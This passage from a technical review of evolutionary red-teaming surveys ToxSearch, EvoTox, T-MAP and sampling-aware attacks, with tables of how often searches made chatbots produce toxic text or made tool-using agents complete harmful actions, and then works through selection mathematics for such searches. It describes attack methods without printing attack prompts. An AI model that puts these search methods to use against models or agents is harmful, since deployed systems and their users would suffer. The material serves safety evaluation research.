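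ToxSearch scores a prompt by sending it to the model once and passing the response to Perspective, a Google service that rates comments, and uses Perspective's toxicity rating, from 0 to 1, as the score. Later versions also penalise refusals. *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) multiplies the score by 0.85 when the response matches common refusal phrases, so a score of 0.40 falls to 0.34. This mild penalty makes the prompt less likely to be chosen as a parent without removing it. Their later paper, *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026), defines a refusal exactly, as a response of one to four sentences that ends in a full stop or question mark and matches one of 78 fixed patterns.

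The search treats prompts that score at least 70% of the current best as elite and deletes those that score 3% of the best or less. It normally picks one elite and one non-elite parent at random. When the best score has not improved for five generations, it adds a second non-elite parent to widen the search. When the average score is falling, it uses two elites and one non-elite instead.

The search then applies ten mutation operators to each parent and two crossover operators to each pair of parents, so two parents give up to 22 children and three give up to 36. A run of 50 generations attempts between 1,100 and 1,800 children, although many never reach the model under test. Shelar and Desell ran the search ten times, and the table shows the averages for seven of the twelve operators. A child is unusable if the writing model refused, ignored the instruction or produced something other than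 a question.

| Operator | What it does | Unusable children | Children that became elite | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym replacement | Swaps words for their opposites | 4.8% | 6.3% | −0.06 |
| Synonym replacement | Swaps words for similar ones | 12.6% | 5.9% | −0.06 |
| Back-translation | Translates the prompt into another language and back | 20.1% | 4.4% | −0.08 |
| Paraphrasing | Rewrites the whole prompt | 40.2% | 3.0% | −0.07 |
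| Informed evolution | Writes a prompt after seeing the ten best so far | 44.0% | 8.3% | −0.18 |
| Semantic fusion | Merges the ideas of two parents | 55.7% | 2.1% | −0.06 |
| Sentence pairing | Joins similar sentences from two parents | 0.0% | 2.0% | −0.06 |

All twelve operators lowered the score on average. The search made progress because a few children in every hundred did well and selection kept them. Informed evolution had the largest drop, partly because the study compared its children with the best of the ten prompts that the writing model saw, but compared the children of other mutations with their own parents. Sentence pairing never produced an unusable child, but roughly three quarters of its children duplicated prompts that the search already had.

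Shelar and Desell conclude that small word-level edits give the best results on a fixed budget. The main evidence is that these edits waste fewer attempts. Of the 66 pairs of operators, only one differed reliably in how often children became elite, while 34 differed reliably in how many children were unusable. The operators therefore differed most clearly in how often the writing model followed its instructions. EvoTox also suggests that this compliance matters, since its scores were higher when the writing model had no safety training, while a larger writing model didn't necessarily help. Showing the writing model the parent's score made no significant difference, and adding a history of earlier attempts made the search significantly worse in nearly all the pairings of models that Corbo and colleagues tried.

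The ten runs produced 437 different elite prompts, with scores from 0.28 to 0.60 and an average of 0.34. According to Corbo and colleagues, a Perspective score can be read as a level of confidence that a text is toxic. On that reading, most of the elite responses were more likely harmless than toxic, and few of the elite prompts would have been in the target set A if it had been defined as all prompts that score above 0.5. The results also vary between experiments. For *Diversifying Toxicity Search*, Shelar and Desell ran the original system five more times with much the same settings. The highest score was about 0.47, compared with 0.73 for a version that divides the population into species. In *Incremental Speciation*, which used 2,000 evaluations per run and a different moderation service, ten runs per version were too few to reliably rank two ways of forming the species. With one measure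 of similarity between prompts, the 95% interval for the difference in score between the two ran from −0.11 to 0.22.

### T-MAP and agents that use tools

An agent can agree to a harmful request but fail to carry it out, for example because it calls a tool with the wrong settings. A judge that reads only the agent's reply may miss this, so *T-MAP* (March 2026) scores what the agent does. Its agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to other software. The judge reads the record of each run and assigns it one of four levels: the agent refused, its tool calls failed, it completed part of the harmful task, or it completed all of it.

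T-MAP keeps an archive of 64 cells, one for each combination of eight kinds of harm and eight prompt styles, and stores the best prompt so far in each. To make a new prompt, it picks a parent from a successful cell and a target cell at random. An analyst model reads the records of both runs and notes why the parent worked and why the prompt in the target cell fell short. The writing model uses these notes and a *tool call graph*, which records, for each pair of tools, how often the second has worked or failed directly after the first, and why. After the new prompt runs, T-MAP updates the graph and replaces the prompt in the target cell if the new one reaches a higher level. The judge breaks ties by comparing the two records.

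DeepSeek-V3.2 served as analyst, writer and judge, and the main target was an agent based on GPT-5-mini. Human annotators rated 96 of the runs to check the judge, and their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.83. The study compared the method with four others. Zero-shot writes one prompt per cell. Multi-trial keeps writing new prompts independently. Iterative refinement revises the prompt in a cell using the record of its own last run. Standard evolution mutates successful parents but doesn't analyse the records. Every method except zero-shot produced 300 prompts in each of five sandboxed environments. The table gives the percentage of cells whose best prompt led to the complete harmful action.

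| Environment | Multi-trial | Iterative refinement | Standard evolution | T-MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | 1.6 | 3.1 | 48.4 | 56.2 |
| Slack | 10.9 | 10.9 | 28.1 | 64.1 |
| Gmail | 3.1 | 15.6 | 10.9 | 46.9 |
| Web browser | 3.1 | 7.8 | 3.1 | 37.5 |
| File system | 31.2 | 40.6 | 71.9 | 84.4 |
| Average | 10.0 | 15.6 | 32.5 | 57.8 |

These percentages are the share of cells for which a method found a fully successful prompt, not the share of prompts that worked. T-MAP's average of 57.8% is about 37 of the 64 cells, using 300 prompts. It led standard evolution by only five cells in the code environment, but by 22 in the web browser.

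Standard evolution had already reduced refusals to 23% of cells, compared with 63% for multi-trial, but it lacked a way to turn compliance into working sequences of tool calls. The record of actions helped with this. In a separate test of T-MAP's parts, removing the tool call graph lowered the success rate from 58.4% to 45.7% and nearly doubled the share of runs that ended in tool errors. Removing the analyst lowered the success rate to 49.8% and raised refusals from 11.9% to 15.6%.

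T-MAP also beat zero-shot and standard evolution on each of nine target models in the code environment. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 still refused relatively often, while Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 were easier targets. All these models are now some months old. The same prompts might succeed less often in real deployments, which usually add permission checks and ask users to confirm actions.

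### How lucky candidates survive

Suppose a tester wants to know which of two prompts triggers a failure more often. Prompt X triggers it in 20% of responses and prompt Y in 30%. If the tester tries each prompt five times, Y gets more hits than X only 50% of the time. They tie 27% of the time, and X gets more hits 23% of the time. If the tester settles ties by tossing a coin, the tester will keep the worse prompt 36% of the time.

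With more candidates, the problem gets worse, because the best score in a large group tends to belong to a candidate that was lucky. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the size of the effect. Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' true rates and e the standard deviation that chance adds to each measurement. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of d = √(s² + e²), and the share of their variance that reflects real differences is h = s²/d². If all these quantities follow bell-shaped distributions, the winner among N candidates leads the group's average by

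measured lead = d × κ, and real lead = h × d × κ,

where κ is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve (1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16).

Suppose 16 prompts have true rates that average 25%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Five tries per prompt give e ≈ 19.4 points and d = 20 points, so h is only about 0.06. The top-scoring prompt appears to be 35 points better than average but is really about 2 points better. With 100 tries per prompt, its measured lead falls to about 12 points and its real lead rises to nearly 7. The formula is rough for five tries, which can give only six different scores, but it shows that selection achieves little when most of the variation in scores is due to chance.

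Hu and Tang tested this on language models that rewrite their own instructions to answer questions more accurately. Selection works the same way here as in searches for failures. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of proposed changes were real improvements. When the search reused the same 16 test questions throughout, the final instruction's score on them was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on new questions. With 256 test questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

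Elitism can preserve a lucky score, because later candidates have to beat it even though the elite might not score as high again. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. It could protect the search from some bad changes but also block small improvements, and their experiments don't show whether it does more harm than good. *ToxSearch* scores each prompt only once, so it can have the same problem. *Incremental Speciation* lists repeated sampling of responses as future work.

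Luck may also explain part of why prompts scored lower when transferred to other models. Shelar and Desell tried ToxSearch's 437 elite prompts once on each of six other small models, and the average score was 30% to 54% lower than on the original model. But the original model's scores appear to be the ones that got these prompts selected as elite, with the highest recorded score used for any repeated prompt. The average would probably have dropped somewhat even if the original model had answered the prompts again. The prompts transferred best to Qwen 2.5 7B, which has a different developer, although the paper concludes that they transferred best within the Llama family.

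This matters when the search uses that score to choose parents, or when someone reports it as the prompt's success rate. It matters little to a tester who needs only one failure, since one toxic response is enough even if it was a lucky sample.

### What repeated scoring costs

Scoring each candidate several times and taking the average makes the scores more reliable. But the standard error falls only with the square root of the number of tests, so halving it takes four times as many. A tester would need to test each of the two prompts above about 100 times to identify the better one with 95% reliability.

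Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, describe a 250-query search that improves prompts for ordinary tasks. It uses 16 queries to measure how noisy the task is, then tests two new candidate prompts at each step. The remaining queries allow 11 steps with 10 tests per candidate, or 4 steps with 25. To choose the number of tests, they aim for a standard error of 10 points, which takes at most 25 tests when each one is a hit or a miss. Every candidate gets the same test questions, so none scores higher because its questions were easier.

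*Feedback Over Form* (2026) recommends three to five runs per candidate. It evolved pipelines of small models that write code, scoring each pipeline once on 25 problems, and found that scores fell by 5–7% when it repeated the tests five times and averaged the results. Three to five runs are reasonable there because each run averages 25 results. For a prompt that gets one response per run, five runs are far too few to detect a difference of 10 points, as the example of X and Y shows.

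One way to reduce computation is to search with rough scores and retest only the best candidates at the end. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) does this with a re-ranking phase. Re-ranking can't recover good prompts that the search has already discarded, but it improves the choice among those that remain. Another option is to decide during the search which candidates to test more. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes TRIPLE, a method that treats choosing a prompt as the problem of finding the best of several options with a fixed number of trials.

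A tester who also wants to report how good the winner is should score it on fresh tests. Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 questions not used in selection. This removed the bias in the reported improvement on average, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. Over whole runs, stricter rules for accepting a change did no better than keeping the instruction with the higher score, so the fresh test was mainly useful for unbiased reporting.

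### Evolution and independent sampling at equal budgets

A fair test of prompt evolution would have the same language model write the same number of variants with and without selection, but many comparisons do not do this. Corbo and colleagues gave EvoTox 50 tests per run and repeated each experiment 100 times. It reliably found more toxic responses than random search with the same number of tests. But the random search drew questions from the dataset that supplied EvoTox's starting prompts and never rephrased them. EvoTox's advantage could therefore come from rephrasing by a model whose instructions state the aim, from selection, or from both. A comparison with 50 independent rephrasings of the same starting question would have separated the two effects.

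*T-MAP* comes closer, because its multi-trial method samples prompts independently from the same writing model. Zero-shot, with one prompt per cell, succeeded in 1.9% of cells. Multi-trial had almost five prompts per cell and succeeded in 10.0%, about what five independent chances of 1.9% would give. Standard evolution reached 32.5% with the same number of prompts, 300, so reusing successful parents roughly tripled the success rate. The benefit varied widely between environments. In the code environment, standard evolution succeeded in 31 cells and multi-trial in one, while in the web browser each succeeded in two.

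That comparison gives each method the same number of prompts to the agent, but not the same total computation. Standard evolution must judge each run before choosing new parents, and T-MAP makes several further model calls for every prompt. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* objects to this kind of accounting in program search. With equal computation, independent sampling could send more prompts, although it would need to be much more productive to close a gap as large as the one in the code environment. In program search, *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* found that independent sampling sometimes beat evolution when each method had $20 to spend on a mathematical problem.

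An attack can also use its computing budget to draw more responses from each prompt. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, compared this with improving the prompt, using five attacks, four open models of up to 8 billion parameters and 100 harmful requests. The attacks normally use almost all their computation on the prompt. One step of AutoDAN, for example, takes as much computation as sampling 322 responses. Moving some of that computation to sampling raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points without increasing the total.

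Beyer and colleagues also drew 50 responses from the prompts at each stage of an attack to see whether the prompts improved. Only GCG, a white-box attack that uses gradients, improved them consistently. PAIR, in which a language model revises a prompt after seeing the response, improved them to a lesser extent. AutoDAN had little room to improve on two of the models because its hand-written starting templates already worked well. So part of the success credited to optimisation may come from having many chances to draw a bad response.

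Improving the prompt can still be worthwhile when queries are scarcer than computing power. With Llama 3.1 8B, sampling 1,000 responses to each unaltered request produced at least one harmful answer for 65% of requests. After 250 steps of GCG, 50 responses per request were enough to reach 84%. Based on figures that Beyer and colleagues report, however, those 250 steps used as much computation as generating about 23,000 responses.

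Reinforcement learning is another way to learn from earlier attempts. *Learning to Inject* (2026) compared evolutionary search with a prompt-writing model trained by reinforcement learning, with 260 queries each. The task was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Evolution was competitive against two small open models. On a set of banking tasks with GPT-5-nano as the target, it succeeded in 13.9% of cases and the trained model in 36.57%. Both methods used a small writing model with 1.5 billion parameters, whereas the original version of the evolutionary attack used Gemini 2.5 Pro and 800 queries. The result may therefore reflect the weak writing model more than the performance of evolution in general.

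The ranking of search methods can also change with the budget. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) varied the number of separate runs and the length of each run in program search. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with a single run was the best with forty. *T-MAP* compares its methods with 300 prompts per environment, and a different method might do best with 3,000.

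Success rates from separate papers are even harder to compare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many claims about which attack is stronger or which system is safer are based on numbers that measure different things. For example, GPTFuzzer's 85% refers to harmful text from chatbots, while T-MAP's 57.8% refers to actions completed by agents.

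## How selection concentrates a population on the target set

All twelve of ToxSearch's operators lowered the score on average, but the search still found better prompts because selection kept the few children that had improved. A simple calculation shows how fast selection can work on any kind of candidate, including images and prompts. It gives the target mass after selection from the target mass before it and the survival rates of candidates inside and outside the target set.

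### Price's equation

The calculation treats the population as a probability distribution over two types, members of the target set A and everything else, and tracks only the share of the population in each. Baake and Gabriel, in *Biological evolution through mutation, selection, and drift*, use the same description for populations so large that chance fluctuations hardly matter. The calculation also leaves out mutation, which can move copies back out of A.

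Let m be the target mass before selection. A fraction s_A of the members of A survive, and a fraction s_N of the non-members, so the overall survival rate is a = m s_A + (1 − m) s_N. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidates are in A, and that selection keeps 80% of them but only 20% of the rest. The survivors are 80 members and 180 non-members, so the target mass rises from 10% to 80/260, or 30.8%. In symbols, the new target mass is

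m′ = m s_A / a,

and subtracting m gives the change:

m′ − m = m (s_A − a) / a = m (1 − m)(s_A − s_N) / a.

The last step uses the definition of a, which gives s_A − a = (1 − m)(s_A − s_N). In the example, the change is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.6 / 0.26, or 20.8 percentage points. For selection rules that copy a candidate several times, s_A and s_N are average numbers of copies, and the algebra stays the same.

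The UK AI Security Institute states this equation for searches over prompts in an appendix to a paper of February 2026, but it is a special case of a much older result. Price (1970), in a short note called *Selection and Covariance*, showed how selection changes the average of any measurable characteristic z:

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / (average of w),

where w is the number of successful copies that each individual leaves. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when individuals with a high z tend to leave more copies. Price derived the equation for gene frequencies but also gave an example from outside genetics. If students' chances of passing a course depend on their IQ, the equation gives the difference in mean IQ between the students who start the course and those who complete it.

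For the target mass, let z be 1 for members of A and 0 otherwise, so the average of z is m. The covariance of w and z is the average of wz minus the product of their averages, which is m s_A − m a. This equals m(1 − m)(s_A − s_N), and dividing by a gives the equation above.

In *Price's equation made clear*, Gardner (2020) explains the covariance as the variance of z multiplied by the slope of the straight line that best predicts survival from z. With only two values of z, the variance is m(1 − m) and the slope is the difference between the two survival rates. If either is zero, selection can't change the target mass. The variance is zero when the population has no members of A or only members of A, and the slope is zero when members of A survive as often as the rest. Searches for failures can run into both problems.

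Price's full equation has a second term for differences between parents and their offspring. In an evolutionary search, this term covers the effect of mutation.

Some critics call the equation empty. Van Veelen and colleagues, quoted by Gardner, compare it to a footballer's advice to win by scoring more goals than the other team. Gardner agrees that the equation is true by definition and cannot be used alone to predict anything, but values it as a general definition of selection. To predict the course of a search, a tester also needs to know how the survival rates will change. The simplest assumption is that their ratio stays constant, but this is badly wrong for some selection rules.

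### The odds rule

Dividing the share of members after selection by the share of non-members removes a from the formula:

m′ / (1 − m′) = (s_A / s_N) × m / (1 − m).

The fraction m/(1 − m) is the odds that a randomly chosen candidate is in A, and s_A/s_N is the survival ratio, R. So one round of selection multiplies the odds by R, and t rounds with the same R multiply them by R^t. Survival rates of 80% and 20% have the same effect on the odds as 8% and 2%. Baake and Gabriel point out that this remains true if another process also removes a share of the population regardless of type.

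Suppose R is 4 and the target mass starts at 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999. Five rounds multiply the odds by 4^5 = 1,024, so they become 1,024 to 999, and just over half the population is in A.

| Generation | Target mass | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.6% | 1.2 |
| 3 | 6.0% | 4.4 |
| 4 | 20.4% | 14.4 |
| 5 | 50.6% | 30.2 |
| 6 | 80.4% | 29.8 |
| 7 | 94.3% | 13.9 |
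| 8 | 98.5% | 4.2 |
| 9 | 99.6% | 1.1 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.3 |

These figures form an S-shaped, or logistic, curve. The gains are small at first because the population has few members of A to copy, and small at the end because few non-members are left to replace. A tester who tracked the target mass would see little change for three generations, then a rise from 6% to 80% over the next three.

Starting from a much lower target mass adds few generations. Starting at one in a million instead of one in a thousand means that reaching half takes ten rounds instead of five. These ten rounds aren't directly comparable to the 3 million draws that independent sampling needs for a 95% chance of one hit, because the odds rule describes only what happens to members of A that the population already has. A random starting population would need about a million candidates to contain one on average, and scoring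 them would take a million queries.

The odds rule has the same form as Bayes' rule for updating a belief on new evidence. A randomly chosen candidate is in A with probability m. Given the evidence that it survived selection, Bayes' rule gives the new probability as s_A × m / a, which equals m′. R is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more likely a candidate in A is to survive than one outside A.

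There is also a version for continuous time. Baake and Gabriel give an equation in which each type's share grows at the type's own growth rate minus the population's average. Without mutation, this is the *replicator equation* of evolutionary theory. For two types with growth rates r_A and r_N, it becomes

dm/dt = m (1 − m)(r_A − r_N),

where dm/dt is the rate at which the target mass changes. The factor m(1 − m) appears again, so the solution is another logistic curve. It multiplies the odds by e^(r_A − r_N) in each unit of time. A difference in growth rates of 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4, therefore reproduces the table.

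### Takeover time

Rudolph, in *Takeover Times and Probabilities of Non-Generational Selection Rules*, defines *takeover time* as the expected number of rounds of selection until a population that starts with one best candidate consists entirely of copies of it. In the large-population approximation, the share of the best candidate only approaches 100%, so the usual calculation stops when one other candidate is left. In a population of N, the odds must then rise from 1/(N − 1) to N − 1. With a constant R, this takes

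2 ln(N − 1) / ln R

rounds. For R = 4, the result is about 7 rounds for a population of 100 and 13 for a population of 10,000.

Goldberg and Deb introduced takeover time in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* and checked this kind of calculation by simulation. In one test, a population of 200 contained a single candidate with 1.5 times the score of the rest. Its share closely followed the predicted logistic curve, and the formula above gives a takeover time of about 26 generations. Their method of sampling parents keeps each candidate's number of copies close to the expected value. Under other selection rules, a single best copy can disappear by chance, and Rudolph describes a rule that loses it in about half of all runs.

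A short takeover time doesn't mean that the search finds a good candidate quickly. Goldberg and Deb stress that their calculation covers only selecting the best from a fixed set. They suggest using it to estimate how long a search can run before mutation becomes its main source of new candidates. For a population of six, the size GenAttack used, a survival ratio of 4 gives a takeover time of between two and three generations, so a search that could run for more than 16,000 generations depends on mutation almost from the start.

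Rudolph prefers a selection rule that never loses the best candidate but spreads it slowly, because the population then keeps other candidates for longer.

### Proportional, tournament and top-fraction selection

So far, R has been a constant chosen by hand. In a real search, the selection rule, the scores and the current population together determine it.

Besides proportional selection and tournaments of k candidates, a search can use *top-fraction selection*, also called truncation selection, which keeps the top share T of the population and discards the rest. In *Adaptation and Self-Organization in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2009), each candidate in that share has the same chance of selection.

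To compare the three rules, suppose a large population has scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and A contains everything that scores above 0.999. The target mass starts at 0.1%. With tournaments of two and a top fraction of one half, all three rules double it in the first generation. The table shows the later generations, with a constant R of 2 for comparison.

| Generation | Constant R = 2 | Proportional | Tournament of two | Top half |
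|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 9 | 33.9% | 1.0% | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| 10 | 50.6% | 1.1% | 64.1% | 100% |

Proportional selection falls behind almost immediately. At the start, members of A have an average score of 0.9995 and non-members have an average of 0.4995, so the ratio R is about 2. But selection also favours the highest-scoring non-members, which raises the non-member average and lowers R. After 100 generations, that average is 0.99, R is 1.01, and the target mass is only 9.6%. The target mass takes about 690 generations to reach 50%.

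Price's equation explains the slowdown. If z is the score itself, the covariance between score and number of copies becomes the variance of the score, and

change in average score = variance of score / average score.

*Hybrid Evolutionary Computation for Continuous Optimization* (2013) reports the same relationship from earlier work on proportional selection. As the population improves, its average fitness rises and its variance shrinks, both of which slow the search.

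Proportional selection is also sensitive to the scale of the scores. If the tester adds 10 to every score in the example, R falls from 2 to 1.05 at the start, although no candidate has become better or worse. Raising the scores to a power strengthens selection instead, which, according to Goldberg and Deb, helps explain why some researchers do it.

Tournaments use only the order of the scores, so rescaling makes no difference to them. For this reason, *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (2023) describes them as more stable than proportional selection. It also notes that larger tournaments select more strongly. The calculation is short. If every member of A scores higher than every non-member, a non-member can win only when all k candidates in the tournament are non-members. This has probability (1 − m)^k, so

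m′ = 1 − (1 − m)^k.

While A is rare, this is roughly km, and R is close to k. As A's share of the population grows, fewer tournaments lack a member of A, and R rises. With tournaments of two, R is 2 at the start, 3 when half the population is in A, and 11 when 90% is. The rise in R is why the tournament column overtakes the constant-R column.

Top-fraction selection changes even more abruptly. While m is smaller than T, all the members of A survive, so s_A = 1. The non-members share the places that are left. These make up a fraction T − m of the population, and there are 1 − m non-members to compete for them, so s_N = (T − m)/(1 − m). Hence

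R = (1 − m) / (T − m).

When the rule keeps the top half, R starts at about 2 and reaches 6 when the target mass is 40%. It becomes infinite at 50%, because members of A then fill every place. R rises because the number of places is fixed, so each additional member of A takes a place from a non-member. The target mass itself doubles every generation until it passes 50%, and the next selection brings it to 100%.

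In practice, the cutoff also moves with the population, so a prompt's chance of survival depends on its competitors' scores. A prompt that scores 0.4 may survive in the second generation but miss the top half in the tenth.

Walsh (2013), a draft textbook chapter on artificial selection, describes truncation as the most efficient rule because it gives a larger selection intensity than any other rule that discards the same share of the population. Selection intensity is the difference between the selected parents' average and the whole population's, in standard deviations. This efficiency applies to the measured score, so if the score is noisy, some members of A fall below the cutoff and some non-members get through, which makes R lower than the formula suggests. Noise weakens the other rules too. *Hybrid Evolutionary Computation for Continuous Optimization* cites experiments by Hancock in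 which noisy scores lowered selection pressure.

Takeover time can vary greatly between selection rules. For 256 candidates with evenly spaced scores, Goldberg and Deb's formulas give about 1,400 generations under proportional selection, 10 under tournaments of two, and about 5 under tournaments of four. Goldberg and Deb also show that a common form of selection by rank has the same expected effect as tournaments of two.

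The rule for removing candidates can matter as much as the rule for choosing parents. Genitor, an algorithm from 1989, produces one child at a time and replaces the worst candidate with it. Goldberg and Deb calculate that the best candidate's share of the population would grow about 2.7-fold for every N children even if Genitor chose parents regardless of score. Its usual preference for high-ranking parents can raise this to 7.4-fold. Goldberg and Deb suspect that such fast growth made the population settle too early on one kind of candidate, and that Genitor's designer turned to large or multiple populations for that reason.

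### When nothing in the population is in the target set

All these calculations start with at least a few members of A. Suppose instead that the base rate is one in a million, the population has 100 random candidates, and the score is 1 for a failure and 0 for anything else. The chance that the starting population contains any member of A is about 1 in 10,000. If it contains none, m and the variance m(1 − m) are both zero, and a stronger selection rule would make no difference because multiplying odds of zero by any R leaves them at zero.

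When all scores are equal, selection can even do harm, because some candidates still get more copies than others by luck. Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025), in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, measure the randomness of selection rules by giving every candidate the same score, switching off mutation, and counting the generations until all candidates are identical. Most common rules eventually remove the population's variety in this way without improving its scores, though some do not, such as a version of proportional selection that gives each candidate exactly one copy when the scores are equal.

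If each generation drew 100 new candidates from the reference distribution, the search would amount to independent sampling and would take 10,000 generations on average to produce a member of A. Selection could then copy that member, but a tester who wanted only one failure would already have it.

A graded score helps because selection can act on it before any candidate reaches A. Suppose that a tenth of all inputs pass a first threshold, a tenth of those pass a second, and so on, up to a sixth threshold that marks the boundary of A. The base rate is still one in a million, but a random population of 100 will have about ten members past the first threshold, and the chance that it has none is only about 0.003%. For this first threshold, m is about 10%, and the odds rule applies from the first generation.

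Selection alone can't move the population past the second threshold unless some candidate is already past it. Baake and Gabriel note that without mutation, only the fittest of the types present at the start survive in the long run. Mutation has to produce candidates past the second threshold by altering those past the first. If a tenth of the altered copies pass the next threshold each time, six batches of 100 candidates, or 600 queries, are enough to put about ten members in A. Independent sampling would need 3 million queries for a 95% chance of one hit.

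A real search can fall well short of this ideal case. Candidates past one threshold may be no more likely than others to produce children past the next. Some thresholds may also be harder to pass than others. If each candidate has a one in a thousand chance of passing the last threshold, instead of one in ten, a batch of 100 has less than a 10% chance of containing one that does.

T-MAP and ToxSearch both use some form of intermediate goal. T-MAP's judge has four levels, so a prompt can get a better rating before any agent carries out the whole harmful action. ToxSearch raises its threshold for elite prompts as the best score rises.

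### When the score can't tell true hits from false ones

A search with plenty of variation can also converge on the wrong responses. Suppose a judge gives high scores to all the real failures, which make up 0.1% of the starting population, but also to harmless responses that make up another 1%. Both groups survive four times as often as the remaining 98.9%.

Selection multiplies true and false hits by the same factor, so there are ten false hits for every true one in every generation. After five rounds, 8.4% of the population are true hits, 83.6% are false hits, and 8.1% are neither. After ten rounds, almost the whole population consists of hits, 9.1% true and 90.9% false, and further selection does not change these proportions.

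The target mass has still risen about 90-fold, so the search has been useful to someone who can check the results by hand. But R has fallen from 3.9 to 1.07 over five rounds. At the start, most non-members are ordinary candidates that score badly, whereas by the end most are false hits. In Gardner's terms, the variance remains but the slope is approaching zero, because being in A now barely improves a candidate's chance of survival.

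If the judge scores false hits higher than true ones, searching for too long reduces the share of true hits. If false hits survive 1.2 times as often as true ones and everything else stays as before, the share of true hits rises to 3.9% after four generations, then falls below 0.3% by the twentieth. The average score still rises in every generation, so a tester who looked only at the score would miss the decline. A later section covers measuring how often real judges make such mistakes.

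The match with Bayes' rule explains why repeating the selection doesn't correct the judge's errors. The likelihood ratios of several pieces of evidence can be multiplied only if the pieces are independent, given whether the response is a true hit. If a judge always makes the same mistake on the same response, the false hits that survive the first round also survive the second, so the second round gives no new evidence about which hits are true.

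A different kind of check can provide new evidence if it doesn't share the judge's mistakes. Suppose people review the final population and accept 90% of the true hits and 10% of the false ones. Acceptance then has a likelihood ratio of 9, so the odds that a candidate is a true hit rise from 1:10 to 9:10, and 47% of the accepted candidates are true hits. A second review with the same accuracy and independent errors would raise that to 89%.

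## Mutation rate, population size and search time

The odds rule describes selection alone. Adding mutation shows how much a search can change its candidates without losing the failures it has found.

### The balance between selection and mutation

The *retention*, q, is the probability that a mutated copy of a target-set member is still in the target set. Suppose that the survival ratio R is constant, that the search has no elitism, and that mutation never brings a candidate into A from outside. If the target mass after selection is x, mutation lowers it to qx. The next round of selection multiplies the odds by R, which gives

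x′ = Rqx / (1 + (R − 1)qx).

The population settles where x′ equals x. If Rq is greater than 1, this happens at

x = (Rq − 1) / (q(R − 1)).

If Rq is 1 or less, the target mass falls to zero. The table shows the result for R = 4.

| Retention q | Rq | Target mass after selection | Target mass after mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 96% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 22% | 7% |
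| 0.25 | 1 | 0% | 0% |

In the second row, mutation halves the target mass from two thirds to one third, which is odds of 1 to 2. Selection multiplies the odds by 4, making them 2 to 1, which returns the target mass to two thirds.

While A is rare, the target mass is multiplied each generation by about Rq, the average number of copies in A that each member of A leaves. When Rq = 1, the target mass declines slowly, and a population that starts half in A still has 1.3% there after 100 generations. With q = 0.2 and Rq = 0.8, the target mass falls to 0.2% in 20 generations.

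In a real search, mutation sometimes brings candidates into A from outside, so the target mass stays above zero. If mutation moves one in 10,000 outside candidates into A and q is 0.2, the target mass settles at about 0.2%. This is 20 times the rate at which mutation supplies new members, but it still leaves nearly all of the population outside A.

### Eigen's error threshold

Suppose that a prompt triggers a failure only while ℓ particular words stay as they are, and that mutation changes each word with probability u. Then q = (1 − u)^ℓ, which is close to e^(−uℓ), and the condition Rq > 1 becomes

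uℓ < ln R.

With R = 4, copies can average at most about 1.39 changes to the words that matter. This means u has to stay below 6.7% if 20 words matter, or below 24% if only five do. The safe mutation rate therefore depends on how much of an input can change without stopping the failure, which a tester seldom knows in advance.

This limit is the *error threshold*, which the chemist Manfred Eigen found in 1971 in a model of replicating molecules where one "master" sequence copies itself faster than all the others. Below the threshold, the population settles into a *quasispecies*, a mixture of the master sequence and close relatives. Above it, the population becomes completely random. The formula for the threshold combines mutation rate, sequence length and selective advantage, and *Adaptation in simple and complex fitness landscapes* calls it the central result of quasispecies theory.

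Hermisson, Redner and colleagues, in *Mutation–Selection Balance*, show that the threshold depends on the shape of the score. A sudden jump in the score always produces a threshold. A score of 1 for a failure and 0 for everything else has the sharpest jump. A whole class of sequences can serve as the master sequence, as a target set does here. If the score changes smoothly, the population may only get gradually worse as mutation increases. In one family of examples, with mutation equally likely in both directions, a score that falls linearly with distance from the best sequence produces no threshold.

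Cerf (2014), in *The quasispecies regime for the simple genetic algorithm with ranking selection*, carried the threshold over to genetic algorithms with large but finite populations. The critical quantity is

π = σ(1 − p_C)(1 − p_M)^ℓ,

where σ is the average number of times the search picks the best candidate as a parent, p_C is the crossover probability, and p_M is the mutation probability for each of ℓ bits. It is roughly the average number of exact copies that the best candidate leaves. If π is above 1, a better candidate has at least a fixed chance of spreading through a sizeable part of the population, however large the population is. If π is below 1, a lone best candidate almost certainly disappears, in a number of generations proportional to the logarithm of the population size. With tournaments of two, σ is 2, so a search that applies crossover half the time has a π below 1 at any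 mutation rate.

Cerf recommends keeping π only slightly above 1, because lowering the mutation rate any further would slow exploration. He also recommends a population larger than ℓ ln ℓ, where ℓ is the string length in bits, which is about 460 for strings of 100 bits. Both recommendations come from a mathematical limit, and Cerf warns that the limit's relevance to real problems is very hard to judge.

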